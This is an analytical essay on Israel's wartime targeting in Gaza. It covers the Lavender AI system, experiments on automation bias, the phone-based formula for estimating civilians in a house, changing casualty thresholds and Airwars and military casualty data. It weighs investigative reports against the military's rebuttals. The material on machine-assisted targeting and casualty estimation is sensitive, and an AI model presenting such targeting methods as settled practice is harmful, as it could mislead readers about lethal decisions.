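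Some of the witnesses had also seen the final approval. One of Abraham's sources had personally authorised the bombing of "hundreds" of homes of alleged junior operatives, and the Times interviewed people who had helped to approve strikes. Grobman's point about the film's witnesses therefore doesn't apply to the earlier reporting. A commander could always reject a target or ask for more evidence, but he would have had little reason to if the file listed the man as a confirmed operative and didn't show how little time anyone had spent checking him.

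Abraham's sources said that nothing in the process would detect a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The military says that a second intelligence officer must approve each identification, which would be a safeguard against such errors. Either the sources never saw this officer's work, or the review was minimal for junior operatives. Figures on how many of Lavender's names officers rejected, and at which stage, would do much to settle the question.

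### Experiments on deference to machine advice

RUSI attributes the hurried reviews to a likely mix of fatigue, pressure to approve targets and automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Schmitt thinks commanders in particular are unlikely to defer entirely to machines.

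Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, final version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers could therefore see who gave up a right answer after wrong advice and who kept a wrong answer despite good advice.

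People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little about AI relied on the algorithm too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point. They invited 529 cadets, and compared the 236 who completed it with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. The researchers suspect that training made them more careful but say they cannot prove it. The opposite result was also plausible, because officers under pressure to act fast might rely on the software more.

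This result offers only modest reassurance about Gaza. The cadets were volunteers earning a little course credit, the median participant finished in 12 minutes, and nobody was pressuring them to produce more targets. If training explains the result, it helps only soldiers who have had it, and the Post's source described poorly trained colleagues using Lavender.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment outside the military, gives some reason to doubt that people become more careful when lives depend on the answer. Participants facing higher stakes tended to defer to the AI more often when it was wrong, although this was a trend rather than a firm result. Overall, participants who took longer to decide were better at sticking to their own correct answers, but they also rejected more good advice.

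Accurate software can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a system was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. B.'s team similarly stopped checking Lavender's work because the software was usually right.

In these experiments, though, the participants looked at an aircraft and reached their own view before they received any advice. B. had formed no view of his own about whether a man belonged to Hamas, had no duty to look at the evidence, and was instructed to treat the rating much like an order. Automation bias explains why people who are free to disagree with a machine often don't. By B.'s account, his superiors had already decided that he didn't need to question the rating, so training him to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless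 they also gave him the time and evidence to disagree.

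## How expected civilian deaths were estimated, and how the estimates compare with recorded deaths

A casualty threshold works only if officers compare it with an accurate estimate of civilian deaths. If an officer may risk up to five civilians and the target file lists five, he can approve the strike even when there are twenty in the house. In earlier wars in Gaza, intelligence staff spent a long time checking how many people were in a house before the air force bombed it. Sources told +972 Magazine that after 7 October 2023 the military largely replaced this work with an automatic calculation.

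### The formula

The software began with the number of people who had lived in the building before the war, which it worked out from the building's size and a list of its residents. It then reduced that number according to how many of the neighbourhood's people seemed to have left:

*Expected civilians in the house = prewar residents × share of the neighbourhood's residents thought to remain*

If ten people lived in a house and half the neighbourhood's residents have left, the formula gives 10 × 0.5 = 5 occupants. If seven people lived there and 30 percent of the area's residents remain, it gives 2.1. For a bomb that destroys the whole house, this number is also the expected death toll.

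Kingsley and his colleagues reported that the military used what they called a "crude statistical model" to estimate what share of a building's residents remained. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached cell towers, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that the people in any one building had left at the same rate as those around them.

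Human Rights Watch may have found some of the underlying data. In May 2024 its researchers noticed that the source code of the military's evacuation website contained population figures for each of the 620 blocks, along with civilian movements, the number of attacks so far and the surnames of the largest extended families. The military had apparently published this data by mistake. The population figures matched a census about ten years old. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but if the software relied on the same census for its prewar population figures, those figures did not include children born after the census.

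Officers had better methods when they had time. Sometimes they hacked a target's phone, which let them listen to the conversations around him and could show how many floors he had climbed. They could also try to trace the phones of the building's other known residents, which might take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers told the Times that officers often lacked the time or resources for such surveillance, particularly when the target was a low-ranking militant early in the war.

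### How a house counted as five can hold twenty

Phone counts are an uncertain guide to how many people have stayed. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions for 2.3 million people, or roughly one for every two residents. A phone with a dead battery also looks the same to the network as a phone whose owner has fled. Dead phones were common because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and the territory's only power station had run out of fuel. Suppose a sector had 1,000 working phones before the war and half its people have left, taking their phones with them. If 200 of the remaining 500 phones have no power, the military detects 300 and concludes that 30 percent of residents remain. It would then count three people in a house that had ten before the war, when the average would be five. None of the sources describes a correction for dead phones.

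Even a perfect count of the people in a neighbourhood can mislead an officer about a single house, because in wartime people gather in the homes they consider safest. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 houses with ten residents each, and half the residents leave while the other 500 crowd into 25 houses. The neighbourhood then averages five people per house, but the occupied houses hold an average of 20.

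| Invented neighbourhood | Number of houses | People in each | Formula's estimate for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty houses | 75 | 0 | 5 |
| Occupied houses | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100 | 500 in total | 500 in total |

In this example, the formula gives the correct total for the neighbourhood, but every occupied house holds four times as many people as estimated. The military waited for targets to come home, so it mostly bombed occupied houses. The errors would cancel out only if it bombed empty houses at the same rate as occupied ones.

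As the sources describe it, the calculation could only reduce the prewar number, so it could not account for displaced families who had moved in. One of Abraham's sources said his unit bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there. Tracing the phones of known residents would not have helped much, because that check also started from the prewar list.

A strike on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023 hit a three-storey house that held far more people than it had before the war. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. Two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside when the bomb fell, and drew a family tree naming them. The surrounding Zeitoun area was largely empty by then. The formula multiplied the number of prewar occupants by the share of residents still in the area, so if a quarter remained, it would have given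 16 × 0.25 = 4. If nobody had left, the result would have been 16. The brothers counted at least 42 dead. The estimate that officers used is not public, so the Times could only infer that the model would have produced a figure of a handful.

The estimates also went out of date. Eight officers said that hours often passed between the assessment of civilian risk and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Islamic Jihad seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women. The air force was supposed to recheck its estimates of who was present but did not always do so.

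If the target has left the house, the military gains nothing by bombing it, so the decision to strike can be badly wrong even when the civilian estimate is accurate. The formula does not estimate how likely he is to be there. Three of Abraham's sources had witnessed a strike on a family's home that turned out not to contain the target.

An estimate for one house is also too narrow when a bomb damages the buildings next door or officers don't know which building the target is in. B. said that in the early period the military "took down four buildings when they knew the target was in one of them". Planners then have to add up the estimates for every building they may destroy. The reports do not describe how the software handled this.

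The errors ran in both directions. One source said the army authorised the killing of about 300 civilians in an attack on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, in the Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023. A resident said the attack destroyed 16 to 18 houses. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis*, a study of the war's first 25 days, lists 92 civilians killed in the camp that day. This is well below 300, though that figure may have been an upper limit rather than a forecast, and some deaths may have gone unrecorded.

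### Whether anyone checked the results

Correcting a model like this requires comparing its forecasts with what happened, but the military seldom counted the civilian dead. One intelligence source said the air force told him only whether the building had blown up. No report describes a test of the casualty estimates like the check done on a sample of Lavender's names.

Two American military officials told the Times that, from November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. According to internal Israeli assessments, air force analysts spent November and December urging colleagues to use more drone surveillance to look for civilians. Little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. When the Times asked about the model, the Israeli military said only that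 its methods in general follow the law.

The military answered the wider charge on 1 October 2026, in a statement on the documentary *NAZA*. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, quotes the military as saying it "does not ignore the aftermath of its strikes". According to the statement, the military assesses its strikes, including for unintended civilian harm, and these assessments have prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents. The Times had also reported that a panel appointed by the chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes.

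These statements could all be true, because a military can review hundreds of incidents without learning whether its estimates were accurate. Airwars had logged more than 7,000 reported incidents of civilian harm in Gaza by late 2024, so even 900 reviews would cover only about an eighth of them. Militaries also tend to review strikes that attracted complaints, which would make the model look worse than it was. A fair test would compare the estimates with counts of the dead for a random sample of strikes, but the military has published no such comparison.

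### The case that estimates reduce harm

Defenders of the military dispute critics' account of these numbers, saying their purpose is to help planners find ways to kill fewer civilians. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post, gave the example of a building with another structure on one side and open ground on the other. The direction of the attack determines whether the neighbouring structure is inside the blast area. A more precise weapon can also reduce the damage. Software can compare such options much faster than a person can.

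Zehavi (2026) is a reserve lieutenant colonel who helped found the military's work on warning enemy civilians and helped design its target approval procedures. She writes in *The Truth Behind the Film "Naza" (Collateral Damage)* that when a planning sheet shows a large number, officers are supposed to reduce the harm by calling on people to evacuate, using precision munitions or cancelling the strike. On her account, the number may be the toll expected without these measures, and the expected toll of the strike that goes ahead may be much smaller. An air force colonel interviewed by Eichner (2026), in *Israeli Air Force pilot rejects NAZA claim*, likewise said that officers assess the risk to civilians at every stage of planning.

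The procedure Zehavi describes has worked in Gaza. In August 2014 the air force wanted to bomb the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. Officers warned two neighbours by phone, then dropped a small projectile on the roof, which is known as a "roof knock". Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 the air force dropped a one-ton guided bomb on his siblings' home while he was visiting, without a warning. The bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family, according to his brother. The military's order of 7 October had made roof knocks optional, and officers told the Times that they became rare.

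The defenders' argument correctly describes what an estimate can do, but it fits strikes on junior operatives poorly. Abraham's sources said the military used unguided bombs against these men to save expensive precision bombs. If one of them lived in a high-rise, where killing him would have required a precision bomb that destroys a single floor, the military left him alone. The estimate could still stop a strike, but officers did not use it to choose a less destructive weapon. Changing the angle of attack protects people next door but does little for a family inside the house that collapses.

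A low estimate can also lead officers to skip the precautions that Zehavi lists. An officer who believes that four people are in a house has less reason to phone a warning or ask for a smaller bomb than one who knows there are 52. Assessing the risk at every stage doesn't correct a low estimate if every stage uses the same resident count. RUSI, which accepts that AI could refine targeting, concluded that the Israeli military had used it in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy.

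A rough estimate was still better than the lack of one in the first week, when, B. recalled, "you didn't really count people" in each house. The formula gives a number close to the full prewar household in a neighbourhood that few people have left. The formula's errors probably grew after 13 October 2023, when Israel ordered everyone in northern Gaza to leave and the residents who stayed began to crowd together.

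### What Airwars recorded in October 2023

There is no official comparison of estimated and actual deaths, so outside counts are the nearest substitute. The Times reported that Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as the group had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier.

Airwars' study covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023, 551 of them fatal. Its researchers collected names, photographs and local reports for each incident and worked out where it happened. They counted at least 5,139 civilians killed, nearly four times the toll of the deadliest month they had previously documented, March 2017 in Iraq. The true number is higher, because they had not yet published about 200 more incidents from the same weeks.

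The study gives totals for incidents that killed at least ten and at least twenty civilians. Subtracting them from the overall figures gives this breakdown:

| Civilians killed in the incident | Incidents | Civilians killed | Share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 356 | 1,210 | 24% |
| 10 to 19 | 130 | 1,783 | 35% |
| 20 or more | 65 | 2,146 | 42% |

The order of 7 October let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Fewer than 20 civilians died in 486 of the 551 fatal Airwars incidents, or 88 percent, and these incidents account for more than half of the recorded deaths. Much of the toll would therefore have fallen within the limit even if every estimate had been exact. This suggests that inaccurate estimates were not the main reason for the number of deaths, but the comparison is loose because an Airwars incident is not always a single planned strike and the counts are minimums.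 For example, most of the dead in the Malaka house are missing from the official records because their bodies stayed under the rubble.

The study supports soldiers' accounts that the model ignored crowding. Airwars found that extended families typically gathered in one home or apartment block. At least 88 percent of the civilians it counted died alongside a relative. On average, each named victim died with 14 family members, compared with eight in the May 2021 war. More than 90 percent of the women and children died in residential buildings.

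Airwars found public evidence that a militant had died in only 26 of the 606 incidents. Those 26 killed at least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants. The other 580 may also have had military targets. Airwars leaves out strikes that harmed only militants, and it counts a person as a civilian unless local sources suggest otherwise. A junior operative who died at home would therefore be recorded as a civilian if his relatives did not mention his role. Even if each of the other 525 fatal incidents had killed one such operative, only about 10 percent of the 5,139 people counted as civilians would have been fighters.

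### The database of dead fighters

*Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine with Local Call and the Guardian, reports figures from a classified Israeli military intelligence list of 47,653 people whom the military considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the list marked 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. Sources familiar with the list said that each confirmed death was linked to a specific piece of intelligence, and that the army regarded the list as its only authoritative count.

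The reporters compared the 8,900 dead fighters with the 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by then, and treated the rest of the dead as civilians. The result depends heavily on the number of dead fighters, as the last two rows of the table show with higher figures.

| Dead fighters | Where the number comes from | Civilians as share of 53,000 | Civilians per fighter |
|---|---|---|---|
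| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% | 6.2 |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% | 5.0 |
| 20,000 | Halevi, January 2025 | 62% | 1.7 |
| 26,500 | Needed for equal numbers | 50% | 1.0 |

The count of 8,900 fighters is probably too low, because the sources said the list leaves out fighters whom the military killed but could not name, and people who joined the fighting without belonging to either group. The total of 53,000 deaths is probably also too low, since studies suggest that the ministry has missed many deaths. The evidence therefore does not establish the investigation's figure of "at least 83%" civilians. But Netanyahu claimed in May 2024, and again that September, that about one civilian had been killed for each fighter. For that ratio to hold in May 2025, the dead would have to include about 17,600 fighters who are not in the database. Even with Halevi's figure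 of 20,000 dead fighters, a clear majority of the dead would be civilians.

The military disputes the ratios. It confirmed that the database exists and did not challenge the figures in its first reply to +972 and Local Call. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to rephrase its answer. It called the figures incorrect but did not give the correct ones. A spokesperson did not immediately explain the change. An official security source said the higher public totals had a weaker basis because early in the war the army relied on commanders to report how many militants they had killed.

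Figures for other periods differ widely. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from Acled, which tracks political violence, for the offensive that began in March 2025. The Yeshiva World's *IDF REVEALS* (September 2026) reports the military's claim that less than one civilian was killed per militant, apparently in targeted strikes since the ceasefire. Neither figure covers the autumn of 2023, when officers relied most on the formula.

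### Why the death toll does not reveal its cause

The ratio of civilians to fighters killed across the whole war is a poor test of casualty estimates because it includes people killed by artillery and gunfire, and fighters who died in battle with no civilians nearby. Airwars' counts of deaths in single incidents are a better test, but they don't include how many deaths officers expected.

Two strikes with similar records can have different explanations. On 31 October 2023 Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp, killing 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters, according to Airwars. The target was Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Three Israeli officers told the Times that he was among the few leaders for whom the military knowingly approved strikes endangering more than 100 civilians. The toll in Jabalia followed from that decision, whereas in the strike on the Malaka house the formula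 would probably have missed most of the people inside.

The choice of weapon also affects how many civilians die. Bombs of 1,000 and 2,000 pounds made up 90 percent of the munitions that Israel dropped in the first two weeks of the war. Two senior Israeli officials said the air force sometimes destroyed whole office towers when a smaller bomb would have killed the target. The military replied that it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels.

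The fourth factor, and the one Israeli commentators stress, is Hamas's conduct. In *‘NAZA’ puts the IDF on trial over Gaza*, Hazut (2026) argues that any serious judgment of the civilian toll must consider the group's use of human shields and its 800 kilometres of tunnels. Where fighters and tunnels are under or inside homes, even a careful attacker with accurate estimates will kill more civilians than on an open battlefield. Hamas's conduct explains less about strikes on men at home with their families, in houses that served no military purpose.

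All four factors may have contributed to the 42 deaths in the Malaka strike. The military said it was aiming at a Hamas tunnel. If so, Hamas had put the family at risk by digging there. The formula would have made the house look nearly empty, the weapon was powerful enough to bring down three floors, and the rules allowed officers to accept some civilian deaths. A death count alone cannot show how much each factor contributed. Working that out would require the estimate, the limit in force, the reasons for choosing the bomb and a reliable count of the dead for each strike. The military should have most of this in its files, though probably not the count.

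## How commanders set and changed the casualty threshold

The Israeli military does not publish its casualty thresholds. Most of the dated figures below come from Kingsley and his colleagues. The Lavender report in +972 Magazine adds figures for junior operatives and senior commanders, mostly without exact dates. A later +972 Magazine investigation, *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, has more figures for commanders. It is based on interviews with 15 officers from Military Intelligence and the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, gave the figure for 2014 in a Washington Post article that the NZ Herald carried.

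| Date | Expected civilian deaths allowed | Target | Who could approve | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | High-level militant | Not reported | Mimran, in the NZ Herald |
| Earlier wars | 0 | Low-ranking militants | Not reported | +972 Magazine |
| Earlier wars | Often 0, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more | All kinds | Officers of unreported rank | Kingsley and colleagues |
| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Up to 20 per strike | Any Hamas or Islamic Jihad fighter, and many kinds of military site | Mid-ranking officers | Kingsley and colleagues |
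| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | Up to 500 a day across all strikes, on top of the limit per strike | All military targets in Gaza | The high command set the cap | Kingsley and colleagues |
| 10 October | No daily cap; still up to 20 per strike | As on 7 October | Mid-ranking officers | Kingsley and colleagues |
| First weeks of the war | 15 or 20 per strike | Junior operatives | Officers, without special permission | +972 Magazine |
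| After about a week | 5, then a higher number | Junior operatives | Not reported | One officer, in +972 Magazine |
| 17 October | 100 or 300 | Ayman Nofal, brigade commander | Not reported | +972 Magazine |
| 31 October | About 300 | Ibrahim Biari, battalion commander | Chief of staff | +972 Magazine |
| 5 November | Up to 10 per strike | Low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry | Mid-ranking officers; special permission above 10 | Kingsley and colleagues |
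| 2 December | More than 100 | Wisam Farhat, battalion commander | Not reported | +972 Magazine |
| Late January 2024 | Up to 10 per strike | Most targets | Mid-ranking officers; special permission for nearly all deadlier strikes | Kingsley and colleagues |

The limits of 20 and 10 did not forbid deadlier strikes. They marked the point at which an officer had to ask a superior.

### Practice before October 2023

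The figures for earlier wars differ partly because they describe different targets. The limit was zero for low-ranking men, whom the military did not then bomb at home. Mimran's figure of one civilian applied to a high-level militant, while the range from Kingsley and his colleagues covers every kind of strike. Mimran's figure still looks low compared with that range, so it may have been a norm that commanders sometimes exceeded.

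Strikes could kill many civilians even when the limit was low. In May 2021 the air force bombed Hamas tunnels under the Rimal neighbourhood of Gaza City, and several residential buildings above them collapsed, killing 44 civilians. An air force source told +972 Magazine that the force's professional staff had warned beforehand that buildings might collapse.

In an earlier case, the limit applied to the deaths of militants. In October 2017 Aviv Kochavi, then deputy chief of staff, ordered the air force to bomb an Islamic Jihad tunnel but to avoid killing more than five of the group's operatives, because he did not want the fighting to escalate. Everyone in the tunnel died, and so did 12 rescuers who went in afterwards, according to Guy Hazoot, who led a division in the area. Such a limit applies only to the deaths that planners expect, and nobody had foreseen that the bombs would fill the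 tunnel with carbon monoxide.

### The order of 7 October

The order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October set the threshold at 20 and also loosened the rules on targets. Earlier campaigns had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. If officers pursued an ordinary fighter at all, they could attack him only when he was alone outside. According to Kingsley and his colleagues, the order let them bomb him at home among his relatives and neighbours. The list of targets also came to include lookouts, money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds, small stockpiles of ammunition, and tunnel entrances, many of them hidden in houses.

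The order also moved approval of strikes down the hierarchy. Mid-ranking officers had never had so much freedom to attack so many targets with such high potential harm to civilians. Strikes close to sensitive sites still needed approval from senior commanders, who regularly gave it. The text of the order isn't public, so it is unclear which ranks counted as mid-ranking.

The officer A. gave Abraham the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. In an earlier war, the military would not have bombed that house to kill a foot soldier. From the afternoon of 7 October, a mid-ranking officer could approve the strike without special permission. He could still do so after the limit was lowered to ten civilians on 5 November.

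When asked about the order, a senior officer told the Times that the military leadership had changed the rules because it believed Israel's existence was at stake. Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel that afternoon, and leaders feared that Hamas's allies in Lebanon would also invade. The military said in its statement to the newspaper that the scale of the attack, Hamas's tunnels and the group's practice of hiding among civilians affected which targets it chose and what precautions it could take.

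The soldiers gave other reasons. When +972 Magazine asked A. about the security rationale for accepting 20 deaths, he answered, "Lethality". He and another intelligence source, D., spoke of revenge, although D. stressed that nobody had explicitly told them that revenge was the aim. Five senior officers told the Times that the mood in the military was *harbu darbu*, a Hebrew expression borrowed from Arabic for attacking an enemy without restraint. Abraham's sources said that a fixed number also saved time.

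Fear of invasion is a good explanation for the haste of the first afternoon, but a weaker one for a limit of 20 that, by the Times' dates, remained the standard for four weeks. By early November, no invasion from Lebanon had come, and Israeli brigades were inside Gaza. Keeping the limit that long makes more sense if commanders had come to believe that killing any fighter, whatever his rank, justified up to 20 civilian deaths. A. described the policy in much the same way, saying it covered anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two.

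### The daily cap

At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October the high command issued a second order, which allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it to Kingsley and his colleagues as a precaution to limit the number of strikes. Schmitt, the West Point scholar, told them that mid-ranking officers might instead read it as a quota to fill. The high command removed the cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were lawful.

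Without a cumulative cap, a limit per strike does not limit the total, because nothing restricts the number of strikes. The most that the rules allow in a day is the number of strikes multiplied by the limit:

*Ceiling on expected civilian deaths = number of strikes × limit per strike*

| Strikes in a day (invented) | Ceiling at 5 per strike | Ceiling at 10 | Ceiling at 20 | Ceiling at 20 with a daily cap of 500 |
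|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 400 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 500 |

These thresholds are upper limits, not forecasts. Many strikes hit empty buildings or open ground, and most of the others fall well short of the limit. In the first 35 days, Israel struck an average of 429 targets a day. If each target had been struck separately at the full limit of 20 expected civilian deaths, the total would have been 8,580 a day. Gaza's health ministry recorded about 250 deaths a day over the first two months, including fighters.

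Under the formula, raising the limit and lengthening the target list together multiplies their effects. Going from 25 strikes with a limit of five civilians each to 100 strikes with a limit of 20 each raises the ceiling sixteenfold, from 125 to 2,000. The order of 7 October both raised the limit and widened the range of targets.

A per-strike limit also makes the level of approval depend on how the expected deaths are divided among strikes. Mid-ranking officers could approve ten strikes that each risked killing 20 civilians, but a single strike expected to kill 200 would have gone to senior generals.

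The cap was the only reported rule that made officers add up expected deaths across strikes, but 500 a day was a loose limit. Over two months it would have permitted 30,000 expected deaths, twice the number of deaths the ministry recorded. Gaza's authorities later reported more than 500 deaths on some days, but it is unclear how many of the dead were civilians or whether they all died that day. If the high command had kept the cap, the cap would probably have stopped strikes only on the deadliest days. Because it counted expected deaths, underestimates would have weakened it further.

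Some officers used a different kind of limit, based on how full a building was. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to use software to estimate casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, the NZ Herald reported. If a building's occupancy was 25 percent or less, the program showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander for a decision. A percentage doesn't limit the number of deaths, even in a single strike. An apartment block that had 200 residents before the war would get a green light with 50 people inside, while a house with three of its eight residents at home would not. This is the closest example in the reports of a limit set in software, but the light did not approve or block a strike, and it is unclear from the soldier's account how commanders combined it with the limit of 20.

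### The tightening from November 2023

The 5 November order halved the limit, but only for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat to Israeli infantry. The old limit presumably still applied to anyone officers considered a threat to the troops. By late January 2024, according to Kingsley and his colleagues, officers needed special permission for nearly all strikes this deadly, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders. The exception is odd, because they also found that senior generals had to approve strikes endangering more than 100 people. Perhaps officers had standing permission to attack certain leaders, or strikes on them went through a separate procedure.

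The limit was still much higher than before the war. Mid-ranking officers could approve most strikes that endangered ten civilians or fewer, whereas in earlier wars they could rarely risk that many. Very deadly strikes on leaders also continued. In July 2024 Israel fired several missiles at a group of militants that included Muhammad Deif, one of Hamas's top commanders, and killed at least 57 people, according to Airwars figures quoted in the Times.

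Abraham's sources said mass strikes on junior operatives ended partly because of American pressure. They also told +972 Magazine that the method had stopped working. Bombing had destroyed or damaged most of Gaza's homes, and almost everyone had left home, so databases that linked men to houses were no longer much use. The officer E. said the military wanted to save bombs in case of a war with Hezbollah. Two officers told the Times that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones.

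Several of these reasons would have reduced the number of strikes even if the threshold had stayed the same. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November 2023 and fewer than 2,500 a month from February to May 2024. These figures don't show how much of the drop came from tighter rules. If E. is right that the mass strikes on junior operatives ended after a week or two, the November order restricted a practice that had largely stopped. Other sources put those strikes later, and if they are right, the order had more effect.

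American pressure was also uneven. Joe Biden, then US president, later recalled telling Netanyahu, on his first visit after the attack, that Israel could not kill large numbers of innocent people to get one "bad guy". But he conceded that Netanyahu had a "legitimate argument" in replying that the militants were spread through tunnels of unknown length. Sources told +972 Magazine that American officials were receiving live updates on the civilian deaths that Israeli commanders had approved for strikes on Hamas leaders. The United States suspended one shipment of 1,800 heavy bombs in May 2024, months after both reported changes to the threshold.

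Over the same period, commanders tightened a separate rule on strikes that might kill Israeli hostages. Six intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that for at least the first six months, officers could bomb a targeted person as long as they had no positive indication that hostages were with him. In November 2023 a strike on a brigade commander's tunnel killed three hostages. In February 2024 six more died after the military bombed a tunnel complex in Khan Younis. The army classified that strike as a mistake and from then on gave more weight to vague signs that hostages might be near. The military investigated these deaths and reported to the families, so commanders learned how many hostages had died under their rule, but they seldom had a comparable count for Palestinian civilians.

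### After fighting resumed in March 2025

A ceasefire took effect on 19 January 2025, and Israel broke it with a wave of airstrikes early on 18 March. Gaza's health ministry said the strikes killed more than 400 people, according to *Renewed Hostilities in Gaza* (2025), a briefing by the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia. The briefing also cites an Israeli official who said the targets were mid-level Hamas commanders, senior political officials and military infrastructure. Strikes two nights later hit several homes and killed at least 85 people, according to local health officials cited in AP's *Israeli strikes across Gaza hit multiple homes, killing at least 85 Palestinians* (2025).

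None of these reports gives a casualty threshold for the new campaign. The Jerusalem Post (2025) described one restriction, that the military would not attack where it suspected hostages might be nearby. The choice of targets suggests that the limits may have been high. The NZ Herald reported in late 2024 that Breaking the Silence put the limit at about 15 for low-level members of Hamas and called it "exponentially higher" for mid-level and senior ones. Nobody has reported whether those values still applied in March 2025. If they did, a campaign against mid-level commanders would have had a higher limit per strike than the one against foot soldiers in October 2023.

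### Where the two investigations agree and differ

Abraham and the Times reporters broadly agree. Both describe a limit of 15 to 20 civilian deaths in strikes on junior operatives, approvals of more than 100 in strikes on some senior commanders, and a later reduction.

Accounts of the first month differ. The senior officer B. told +972 Magazine that the limit for junior operatives was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and then rose again. Kingsley and his colleagues report that the limit was 20 from the first afternoon and was not lowered until 5 November. B.'s figure of 15 also doesn't match any of the four levels in the military's protocols, which allow zero, five, 10 or 20 deaths.

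The accounts may differ because B.'s command set a lower limit than the high command did. The order of 7 October allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilians but did not require a regional headquarters to permit that many. B. may also have misremembered, or the high command may have issued orders that the Times did not see. The difference probably had little effect in the first week, when, according to B., officers attacked "almost without considering collateral damage".

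B. complained that attacks became much harder in the following weeks, when the threshold dropped to five. His complaint is the best evidence in either investigation that a lower threshold stopped strikes that officers wanted to carry out. Commanders later raised the number again, which suggests that they found five too restrictive, but B. did not say who made that decision or why.

The sources also disagree about strikes on senior Hamas commanders. The Times describes strikes endangering more than 100 civilians as occasional exceptions, aimed at a handful of Hamas leaders, that senior generals or sometimes politicians had to approve. D. described something closer to a scale, telling Abraham "We had a calculation", with one number for a brigade commander, another for a battalion commander, and so on. Both accounts could be right if staff had a rough figure for each rank and generals still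 decided each case.

### Strikes on senior commanders

Ibrahim Biari, the target of the Jabalia strike, led Hamas's battalion there. Israeli ground troops were operating in the area in late October 2023. A senior targeting officer in the Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for Gaza, argued that Biari was "killing soldiers right now" and had to be removed. A security source involved in the strikes told +972 Magazine that the permitted number of civilian deaths was "around 300" but the calculation was imprecise. He said that Halevi, the chief of staff, personally approved the strike after deliberating.

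One source said the military deliberately flattened a residential block in the 31 October attack. A Wall Street Journal analysis of satellite images found that at least 12 residential buildings were levelled. Airwars' *The Killings They Tweeted*, a study of strikes for which the Israeli military posted video, puts the minimum at 149 civilians killed, including 85 children, more than Airwars' other estimate of 126 to 143. A military spokesperson told +972 Magazine it was "baseless" to say that the military had approved and carried out a strike expected to kill hundreds of civilians.

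If the source's figure of 300 is right, the strike killed about half as many civilians as commanders had been prepared to accept, or somewhat fewer. The recorded tolls are minimums, but nothing suggests that deaths exceeded the number Halevi had approved.

Sources disagree about how many civilian deaths commanders approved for the Bureij strike on Ayman Nofal two weeks earlier. Two said up to 300, and another said 100. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* lists 40 children and 28 women among the at least 92 civilians killed. If commanders approved 100, the forecast was close to the recorded toll, but if they approved 300, they were willing to accept about three times as many deaths.

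The numbers were so high partly because the military didn't know exactly where these men were. For a commander in a tunnel, intelligence staff often had only what they called a "polygon", an area where they thought he was. The air force then "tiled" the area with bunker-buster bombs at intervals, hoping to hit the tunnel, trap him inside or suffocate him with the gas the bombs release. The buildings above collapsed, and the residents had no warning. The less precisely officers could locate a man, the more buildings they had to destroy and the more civilian deaths commanders had to approve. In at least three major strikes of this kind, the intended target survived, including two aimed at the commander of Hamas's Rafah Brigade.

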